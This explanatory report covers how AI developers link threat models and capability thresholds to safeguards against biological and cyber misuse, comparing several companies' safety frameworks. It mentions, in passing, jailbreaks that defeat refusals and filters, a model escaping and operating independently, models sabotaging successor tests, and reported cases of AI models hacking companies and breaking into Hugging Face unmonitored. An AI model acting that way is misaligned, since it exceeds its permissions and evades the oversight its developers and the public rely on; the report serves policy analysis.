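# How threat models and capability tests determine the safeguards an AI model needs

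## How AI developers tie safeguards to capabilities

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have to decide which protections each new model needs before people use it. They have worked through this decision furthest for biological weapons. If a company's tests suggest that its new model might guide someone with little laboratory experience through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen, the company can release the model as it is, add a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, answer such questions only for vetted researchers, or withhold the model entirely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, reports that several companies facing this choice in 2025 could not rule out meaningful help to novices and released their models with additional safeguards.

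Since 2023, the leading AI developers have tied a model's protections to its abilities, saying that they must do more to contain a model that can do more dangerous things. They don't give every model the strictest protections available because that would be expensive and would hurt honest users, since the knowledge that helps a weapon-maker also helps medical researchers.

### From a feared harm to a tested ability

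Developers start with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a given harm with an AI model, the steps involved, and which step the model makes easier. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky hypothesizes that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make and use them. The main obstacle in this threat model is a lack of expertise. If it were a lack of materials, a knowledgeable chatbot would matter less and controls on laboratory supplies would matter more.

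A model's uplift is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. The result depends heavily on which tools are chosen as the baseline. For help to novices, OpenAI's baseline is the set of tools available in 2021, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares companies' policies. A company that used today's search engines and rival chatbots as its baseline would find less uplift in the same model.

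Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the effect of AI on harm into arithmetic. For each route to harm they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from one success (h). They do this once with AI and once without, and take the difference:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

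Uplift is the rise in P. A model can also draw in more attackers, which raises N, or make each successful attack worse, which raises h. Anterola and colleagues found too little public evidence to support a numerical limit for biological weapons, so in that case the formula is mainly a list of what one would need to know.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire. In his example, a model reaches the tripwire when its interactive advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

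To find out whether a model is near that point, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would contribute to severe harm. Ideally, researchers would give determined people without relevant training some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Participants can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is fairly realistic but slow and costly. A human expert can play the part of a future model and advise novices over chat, so that researchers learn which steps need advice most. Question-and-answer tests in biology and chemistry are far cheaper and were the usual practice when Karnofsky wrote.

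Quick tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but they can't confirm one. A model that fails easy questions would probably give poor advice on weapons, but a model that answers them well might too. Anthropic (2026), explaining changes to its safety policy, wrote that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. As a result, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.

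A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A highly capable model with strong safeguards may pose less residual risk than a weaker model with none. For that reason, as Bengio and colleagues describe, developers commonly commit to assessing a model twice, first for its capabilities and then for its residual risk.

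### Four kinds of safeguard

The first kind of safeguard limits what users can get out of the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller filtering systems) on inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and close accounts. They can also check who a customer is and lift a filter for trusted biologists. These measures address misuse by people who reach the model through the developer's own service. Their main persistent weakness is jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or splitting up a request so that the model complies anyway.

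Filters and refusal training don't help if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model without the filters and train the refusals away. Securing the weights against theft is therefore a second kind of safeguard, and the limits on users depend on it. A developer that publishes its weights gives up both kinds of safeguard. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of each form of release with a multiplier on expected harm. They set it at 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's service and below 1 for restricted access, and allow it to exceed 1 for open weights. These multipliers are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions and have the weakest evidence of anything in their cyber calculation.

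The third kind of safeguard, alignment and oversight, addresses dangers that come from the model itself. For example, a model that does much of the work inside an AI company might, deliberately or not, sabotage the tests of its successor, and filtering customers' questions would not prevent that. Alignment means shaping what the model tends to do and checking for tendencies to deceive or manipulate. Oversight guards against the possibility that this shaping has failed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests measures that include monitoring the model's behaviour inside the company, restricting what it can access, and reviewing the code it writes.

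Finally, a developer can limit development or release. It can open the model to a small group first, offer it only to vetted organisations, keep it for internal use, or stop training. Such limits work against every harm on the list because they remove the opportunity for it, but they also cost a company more than any other safeguard. Limits on release alone do not cover dangers that exist before release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and the model can also speed up AI research, which would bring the other dangers sooner. Reducing these risks requires limits on training and internal use.

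Developers combine these measures, an approach known as defence-in-depth, hoping that one layer will stop what another lets through. This is reasonable only if the layers fail independently. If the same jailbreak defeats both a filter and the model's refusals, the two together provide little more protection than one.

### The if-then commitment

Developers link the threshold to the safeguard with an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place". They also promise to delay release, or development, if Y is not ready. In Karnofsky's example, a company whose model reaches the weapons tripwire may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

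The idea took public form in September 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. A week later came METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general account of what such a policy should contain. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities; at the time it was called ARC Evals, and it became METR, an independent nonprofit, that December. Its account has five components:

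- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to go on
- protections, the safeguards needed to contain the risk
- evaluation, the procedure for catching early warning signs
- response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the company kept its word

METR illustrates both parts of the commitment with a bioweapons example. A developer must not deploy a model, even internally, if it cannot stop users from getting help with such weapons. If it cannot protect the model's weights, it must secure them as well as it can and build no further models of that kind until its security improves.

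Anthropic organised its version into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It specified the lower levels and left the higher ones largely undefined, expecting to fill them in as it learned more.

Part of the policies' appeal was political. People who expected dangerous models soon could agree to them because safeguards would soon follow, and so could people who thought the danger remote, since little would be required of developers beyond some testing. METR made this argument provided that the evaluations were accurate enough, and warned that the science of such tests was very new. It also called the policies a first step and no substitute for regulation, and allowed for an exception if less cautious rivals pressed ahead.

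Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the idea and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, says it had three original aims. The first was to create urgency inside companies, since a firm that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will work hard to have it ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to let companies try out practices that governments might later require. The third was to build shared knowledge of the risks as companies connected their test results to threat models. He says that bringing about a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core aim.

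Anthropic judged in 2026 that the first aim had largely worked. It says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, which were part of the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require published frameworks. The aim of shared knowledge was the least successful. Thresholds that had looked clear proved ambiguous when models approached them, and a company unsure of its own result could not make a strong case to others. Because Anthropic was assessing its own policy, its claims of success are less credible than its admission of failure.

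### How widely developers have adopted it

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four joined later. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. METR's December 2025 comparison names the twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Anterola and colleagues still used that comparison in July 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Minimax among the companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework.

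METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks it reviewed and security for model weights in eleven, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. A framework without capability thresholds does not make if-then commitments, because it does not state which capabilities would trigger its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five large developers with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

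### Who decides, and in what order

A developer that follows its framework makes roughly this sequence of decisions:

1. It describes the threat model.
2. It sets the capability threshold at which that threat becomes serious.
3. It tests the model and judges whether the evidence places the model below the threshold, above it, or neither.
4. It chooses safeguards that act on the steps in the threat model.
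5. It judges whether those safeguards are strong enough, given the residual risk.
6. It releases the model, restricts it or holds it back.

The company's safety teams do most of the work in the first five steps, and its executives carry out the last. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, internal specialists draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends in large part on marginal risk, which is the risk one developer's model adds to what others already offer.

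Outside evaluators run their own tests and give a second opinion on a developer's reasoning. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies on these companies for access to their models, which limits what it can assess without their cooperation. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report both covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Under the policy, reviewers may publish their disagreements but have no veto.

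Government institutes provide technical staff who do not work for the developer. By 2024, Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had shown how easily testers could jailbreak the models then available. Legislators can make voluntary promises legally binding, and so far they have mostly required companies to publish and follow a framework. At the fifth step, the developer still decides largely on its own whether to accept a risk. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking that decision before release.

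Putting safeguards in place can also change what a developer recommends or promises next, because it learns how much money they take, how much delay they cause and how much less useful they make the model. Anthropic found these burdens acceptable for its ASL-3 safeguards, but judged that some of the protections in its earlier policy for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited RAND, a research institute that grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker it should stop. RAND describes SL5 as "currently not possible".

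In February 2026 Anthropic responded by separating what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ in the current policy's entry for models that could replace the scarce specialists able to design new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protection strong enough to defeat well-resourced attackers, probably around SL4. It promises that its own safeguards will be at least as strong as they are now and cover more kinds of use, and that it will advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

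## What a threat model must specify to point to a safeguard

One model can need different safeguards against different attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, against two biological threats: individuals or small groups making a known weapon, and expert-backed teams developing a new one. The company had aimed its strongest filters only at the first threat, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It judged the model too weak to give an expert team much help, and it worried that wider filters would hold back useful research in the life sciences.

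A threat model, unlike a capability alone, can point to a safeguard if it specifies who the actor is, what resources they have, how they would get access to the model, which steps lead to harm, which of those steps currently limits them, and how large the harm would be.

### How each part changes the safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI companies support, compared its members' thresholds for biological weapons in its *Issue Brief* (2025). It reports that every member's thresholds covered help to people with little scientific training, and several members added a threshold for trained experts. Beginners need a model to explain procedures and diagnose mistakes. People with doctorates in the field can do much of that themselves and gain more from help with design, so a filter built around beginners' questions may miss theirs. If the actor is one of the developer's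 employees, the company needs controls on its internal tools rather than filters on the public product.

An attacker's resources include money, equipment and time. In the policy that the Forum compared, Anthropic assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. An attacker on a year-long project needs a jailbreak that keeps working, so a developer can greatly hinder the project by finding and closing jailbreaks quickly. This is less useful against someone who needs the model for only one evening, because they may finish before the jailbreak is closed.

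An attacker's route to the model determines where a safeguard has to go. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* matches the assumed attacker to the form of release. If Meta runs the model on its own servers, its testers assume an attacker who tries jailbreaks. If it publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, they also assume one who retrains it. Developers can overlook a route. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Improving the classifiers would not have protected that route.

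A threat model must also specify the steps that lead to harm. For a biological weapon, the Forum lists forming a plan, acquiring materials and equipment, designing and formulating the weapon, and releasing it. Someone could intervene at any of these steps, but an AI developer controls only the help its model gives.

The bottleneck is the step that stops the actor today. A model that makes an already easy step easier adds little risk, so the Forum recommends testing whether a model helps with the hard steps significantly better than other available resources do. Anthropic used the same reasoning to drop radiological and nuclear weapons from its detailed analysis, arguing that access to materials limits those weapons more than knowledge does. It still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

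Finally, the size and speed of the harm determine whether a developer can safely wait to respond until some harm has occurred. Anthropic gives chemical weapons lower priority than pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It expects that chemical attackers would need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, giving authorities chances to catch them. Monitoring and account closures can work against harm that builds up this way, as they can against fraud. A single release of a pandemic pathogen may be impossible to correct, so the safeguard has to work beforehand.

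### A novice with a public chatbot

Suppose someone with an undergraduate science education wants to make and release a known pathogen. They have modest funds and several months, and they use a public chatbot. Their main obstacle is a lack of expertise, and the possible harm is a pandemic. Since August 2026, Anthropic has acted as though its models can significantly help such people, according to a news report on Webull, a trading platform.

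Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of exchanges with the model over weeks or months, because the biological work takes months. It therefore worries most about a jailbreak that works on the whole range of forbidden questions without making the answers worse.

Refusals act at the step where someone asks a model for advice. They stop a person who asks directly, but Anthropic says many widely known jailbreaks get past them in most of today's models. A novice could find one of these jailbreaks with a web search.

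Classifiers act on the same step from outside the model, and under this threat model they can be useful even if they are imperfect. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that an effective, publicly known jailbreak of its classifiers would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A novice would then keep losing access to advice in the middle of the project. This argument assumes that the novice needs continuing help. Anthropic concedes that a novice might instead work from a complete plan obtained in one session, and it is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

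Account checks do little in a service that anyone can join, but they matter where the developer turns off the classifiers for trusted customers. In February 2026, one life-sciences company could hold up to 10,000 of these exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them, not counting government users with security clearances. Checks on exempt accounts make it harder for a novice to pose as a trusted researcher or use a stolen login.

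Weight security protects against novices only indirectly, by stopping a more skilled thief from copying the weights and sharing them. Anthropic relied on this point in May 2025 when it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to gain access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

The remaining safeguard is DNA screening, which an AI developer can argue for but can't impose. Firms that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what sequences they request. These checks apply when someone tries to acquire materials, and they work whichever chatbot gave the advice, including an open-weight model with no filters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) accordingly covers safeguards for society as well as technical ones for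 developers.

### The same model and a well-funded team

A different threat model replaces the novice with a group that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the kind of team Anthropic describes in its current policy. This group wants a new weapon but has none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead the work. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already caught scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology.

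The table compares the two cases. Its ratings are judgements drawn from the two threat models, not measurements.

| Safeguard | Step it acts on | Against the novice | Against the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Getting advice | Weak alone | Very weak; the team can develop its own jailbreaks |
| Classifiers | Getting advice | Strong, if the novice needs help for months | Weaker; the questions look like ordinary research |
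| Account checks | Getting access without filters | Useful for exempt accounts | More useful, but a real laboratory may pass them |
| Weight security | Getting an unguarded copy | Indirect | Central |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Acquiring materials | Strong | Weaker; the team may avoid suppliers or order something unfamiliar |

Classifiers become less useful because a team designing a weapon and a team designing a vaccine may ask the same advanced questions. A filter wide enough to stop the weapons team would often block vaccine research too. Anthropic wrote in February that it was not clear whether very low risk was achievable here with trade-offs society should accept, although it has since promised wider coverage. The customer's identity becomes more informative than the question, which favours account checks. These are also limited, because a state weapons programme can operate from a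 genuine institute.

Weight security becomes central when the threat model includes a capable team. If such a team stole the weights, it would escape the refusals and classifiers, and it might also restore knowledge that the developer had tried to leave out. Anthropic removed some material from Claude Opus 4.6's training data to make the model less dangerous, and it thinks a sophisticated thief could plausibly reverse this by fine-tuning.

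### How developers build threat models

Meta starts with workshops in which its staff and outside experts identify a catastrophic outcome to prevent, then describe threat scenarios, which are chains of events that could lead to it. They list the capabilities a model would need to contribute to each scenario and design tests for those capabilities. One of Meta's biological outcomes is the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small cell succeeds at complex laboratory work, and the capabilities that would enable this include explaining technical material to a non-expert.

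An outcome must meet four criteria to enter Meta's framework. Meta must be able to trace a plausible path to it that testers can simulate. The harm must be catastrophic. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about in the same way with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Because of the last two criteria, a harm, however serious, goes to Meta's other safety processes if it grows slowly or if today's tools already allow it.

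In cybersecurity, Meta's analysts break an attack into stages such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving through the network. They look for the stage that most limits attackers and test whether a model can automate it. The method suits cyberattacks because testers can run the whole attack on a practice network. For biological weapons, testers have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion. Anthropic formed its view of the threat from novices with help from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop that the Forum organised.

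Experts disagree most about what the bottleneck is. Many believe that a novice with perfect written instructions would still fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing laboratory work. If so, blocking written advice prevents less harm than it seems to. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) disputes that tacit knowledge is such a barrier, using historical cases, mainly that of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do difficult chemistry, but it is weak evidence about whether a novice could grow viruses.

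Experiments have not settled the matter either. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an earlier RAND study that gave 45 participants either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in the quality of their attack plans. Models have improved a great deal since. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, with a model's help, people with limited training can now perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. This weakens the case that expertise is a barrier in planning and analysis, but does not show whether it remains one in laboratory work.

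### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

A few researchers have tried to quantify whole threat models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for thirteen possible advances in AI and for various safeguards.

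The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, the figure rose to 1.25%. The researchers then added two measures. AI companies would keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would require DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. The median fell to 0.4%. Measured against the baseline, the measures removed most of the added risk:

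(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89, or about nine-tenths

The package covers the novice's two main needs, advice and materials, so the result fits the analysis above. But the result is a forecast by people who had to assume that the safeguards would work as described. The headline figure also doesn't separate the benefit of the AI companies' safeguards from the benefit of DNA screening.

Most participants had expected that models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Experts had put the annual risk at 1.5% if a model reached that level.

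The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about a randomised trial of novices in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most participants slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double, as would be expected if laboratory skill is one obstacle among several. A developer that treated measured uplift as a direct measure of risk would therefore overstate the danger.

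### A trigger without a threat model

Anthropic's first policy shows what can go wrong when a developer chooses a capability first. In 2023 it made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a trigger for the ASL-3 safeguards. This is, roughly, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain the money or computing power it needs, and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic demoted the trigger to a checkpoint, so a model that reached it would prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not require them.

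The company said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that these abilities, at the level it first described, did not justify ASL-3. Most parts of a threat model were missing. The actor was the model itself, but the threshold did not specify what the model would do after copying itself, what currently prevented that, or how much harm would follow. The safeguards also fit poorly. Security controls might keep a model from sending its weights out of the company, but filters on customers' biology questions would not affect its behaviour.

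Anthropic kept the concern in its February 2026 report, which lists a model escaping and operating independently as one of eight pathways within a wider threat model of sabotage. The report also describes monitoring and security controls relevant to that pathway. At the time of the demotion, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, saying that progress might outpace its ability to test for new dangers.

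Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews AI companies' safety documents, takes a less charitable view and expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he argues that companies should make real sacrifices before loosening a commitment. Anthropic had a good reason for its 2024 change, but a company with a weaker reason could justify a change in the same words. If the threat model had been public from the start, outsiders could have checked which part of it had changed.

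### Threats that are missing from the list

If safeguards follow from threat models, a threat that nobody has modelled gets no safeguard. Meta admits that it cannot have anticipated every scenario. Anthropic is more confident about misalignment, claiming in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that preparing for eight listed pathways teaches a developer little about how it would cope with a ninth.

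Anthropic's general defence of a short list is that concentrated work yields strong safeguards, some of which also help against other threats. Securing a model's weights, for instance, makes theft harder whatever the thief plans to do with them. Developers also look for threats they missed. Meta adds threats in response to incidents and near misses, and Anthropic (2026) reported in September that its threat-intelligence team had disrupted misuse in seven areas, including surveillance and fraud. These defences are reasonable for threats that resemble known ones or cause small incidents first, but they don't help with a catastrophe that comes without warning, which is the kind these policies exist to prevent.

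The choice of threats is also a policy decision, and developers disagree about it. Anthropic's core list covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Mowshowitz calls its omission of cyberattacks odd. Meta includes three cyber outcomes. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan as though each new model could reach its "High" level of cyber capability. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

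One reply is that Anthropic ranks threats by likely damage and by how hard they are to defend against, and considers defences against cyberattack easier to build than defences against a pathogen. Its threat-intelligence team also handles cyber misuse separately. But Anthropic's proposed framework for legislation lists offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks that developers should have to address. The case for taking cyber threats seriously is also stronger because Anthropic's own models hacked companies without its knowledge in three incidents, which US legislators asked about in a letter that the Office of Representative Casar (2026) released in August.

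Anthropic's models have cyber safeguards even though cyberattack is not on the list. But the policy doesn't specify a level of cyber capability at which the company must strengthen them, so outsiders have no promise to hold Anthropic to.

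## How capability thresholds and required safeguards are written

Outsiders can hold a developer to an if-then commitment only if the developer has written down which capability triggers it and what it will do in response. Both are hard to word precisely. In Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, one trigger is a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. The recommended response is for the developer to make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Careful readers could disagree about whether a model's help is significant or a developer's argument is strong.

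### Capability, risk, compute and test scores

A capability threshold describes something a model can do or can help someone do. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model crosses one such threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Developers and regulators also use three other kinds of threshold.

A risk threshold is the highest tolerated probability of a specified harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) gives an example: the likelihood that cybercriminals will use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Testing the model alone can't show whether this limit is met, because the probability also depends on how many criminals try and how well their targets defend themselves.

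A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Compute thresholds are convenient because developers can work out the number before training starts. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, since better methods get more out of the same computing power, and it does not show which abilities a model will have. It is therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine than for choosing their safeguards. Anthropic used it this way in 2024, when it scheduled a full round of tests for every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method.

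Finally, an early-warning score is a test result that prompts a closer look. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A score that reaches one is a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs that score with other evidence and can order deeper studies. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the equivalent "alert thresholds" are slightly below the capability thresholds, to warn Google when a model might cross a capability threshold before its next full assessment.

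Meta calls its levels "risk thresholds", but they are closer to capability thresholds. Meta defines them by how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe, without saying what probability of catastrophe it would tolerate.

### Why developers use capability as a stand-in for risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

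Risk estimates are not yet good enough to base a release decision on, because they require guesses about attackers, defences and luck. Choosing a capability threshold requires similar guesses, but the company can leave them unstated. If it sets the threshold at "meaningful" help to a novice, it has decided that slightly less help is tolerable, and readers can't tell what probability of disaster it had in mind.

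The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for an epidemic that kills over 100,000 people can show how an explicit limit would work: 0.3% a year at baseline, 1.25% with AI that helps novices synthesise influenza virus, and 0.4% once safeguards are added. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points:

added risk without safeguards = 1.25 − 0.3 = 0.95 points

added risk with safeguards = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points

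On these forecasts, AI with that ability would far exceed the limit without the safeguards and fall just within it with them. But the regulator would be accepting at least 100 additional expected deaths a year (0.1% of 100,000). A company has an obvious reason not to publish such a number, and it is doubtful that a company should choose it. Koessler and her co-authors regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds.

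Developers can measure capability more reliably than risk, for example by testing whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. But such tests can miss abilities that users later draw out with better tools and prompts, so OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound. If a company bases safeguards on measured capability, a model it underestimates will get too few. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

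Many capability thresholds also include part of the risk estimate they are meant to make unnecessary. Google's biological threshold, for example, applies to a model whose help to attackers results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", which no test can measure directly.

Google sets its capability thresholds so that a model below them shouldn't add much risk. It traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. If a model lacks those capabilities, Google deems its risk acceptable. This reasoning doesn't cover paths that Google failed to foresee, or harms that are serious but not severe. Google partly addressed the second gap in April 2026 by adding a lower tier of thresholds for "significant" harm.

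The weakest premise is that the same capability will be about as dangerous next year as it is today. Better screening of DNA orders would make a knowledgeable model less dangerous, and a new supply of cheap laboratory equipment would make it more so. Developers can measure uplift against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests using the best AI models of 2023 for new weapons. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from moving, but the danger at that threshold can still change.

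Together, the premises support using capability as a signal to build safeguards early, but not treating a model just below the threshold as safe. Companies have largely skipped the step that Koessler and her co-authors put first. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high.

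### Four frameworks side by side

Three of the four leading American developers with detailed frameworks replaced theirs in 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists version 3.1, from 17 April, as the latest. Meta announced its second version on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the second, from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework.

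OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help a novice make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process for a threat without human intervention.

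Google's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April it added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, which so far exist only for the weapons category and for misalignment.

| Developer | Levels | What each level triggers | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
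| OpenAI, version 2 | High, Critical | High: security controls and, in most cases, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | High: before release, with security during development. Critical: during development |
| Google, version 3.1 | Tracked, Critical | Tracked: safeguards and an assessment of residual risk. Critical: also a safety case and a recommended security level | Misuse: before external release. Misalignment and AI research: also before high-risk internal use. Weight security: during development too |
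| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Four thresholds: known weapons, new weapons, misaligned models, automated research | Anthropic's planned safeguards, alongside a recommended argument for the whole industry | No single starting point; Risk Reports cover released models and some internal ones |
| Meta, version 2 | Moderate or lower, High, Critical | High: tighter control of the weights, and safeguards that bring risk down to moderate. Critical: the same, with limits on further development | High: before release. Critical: during development |

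The frameworks differ most in what they require before release. OpenAI and Meta each have a top tier that can stop development. Google can continue developing a model at any level if it judges the security of the weights adequate. Anthropic's promises to delay development depend mostly on what its rivals do, although it says it would consider pausing in other cases too.

Some of the exceptions matter as much as the levels. Meta promises to control access to a Critical model's weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but attaches no such condition to its promise for the less dangerous High tier. Meta also says that it assigns levels before counting safeguards, yet one way a model can become Critical is if its risk cannot be mitigated in the planned deployment. A company confident in its safeguards could therefore place a dangerous model in the High tier. Google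 can depart from its recommended security level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because that security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

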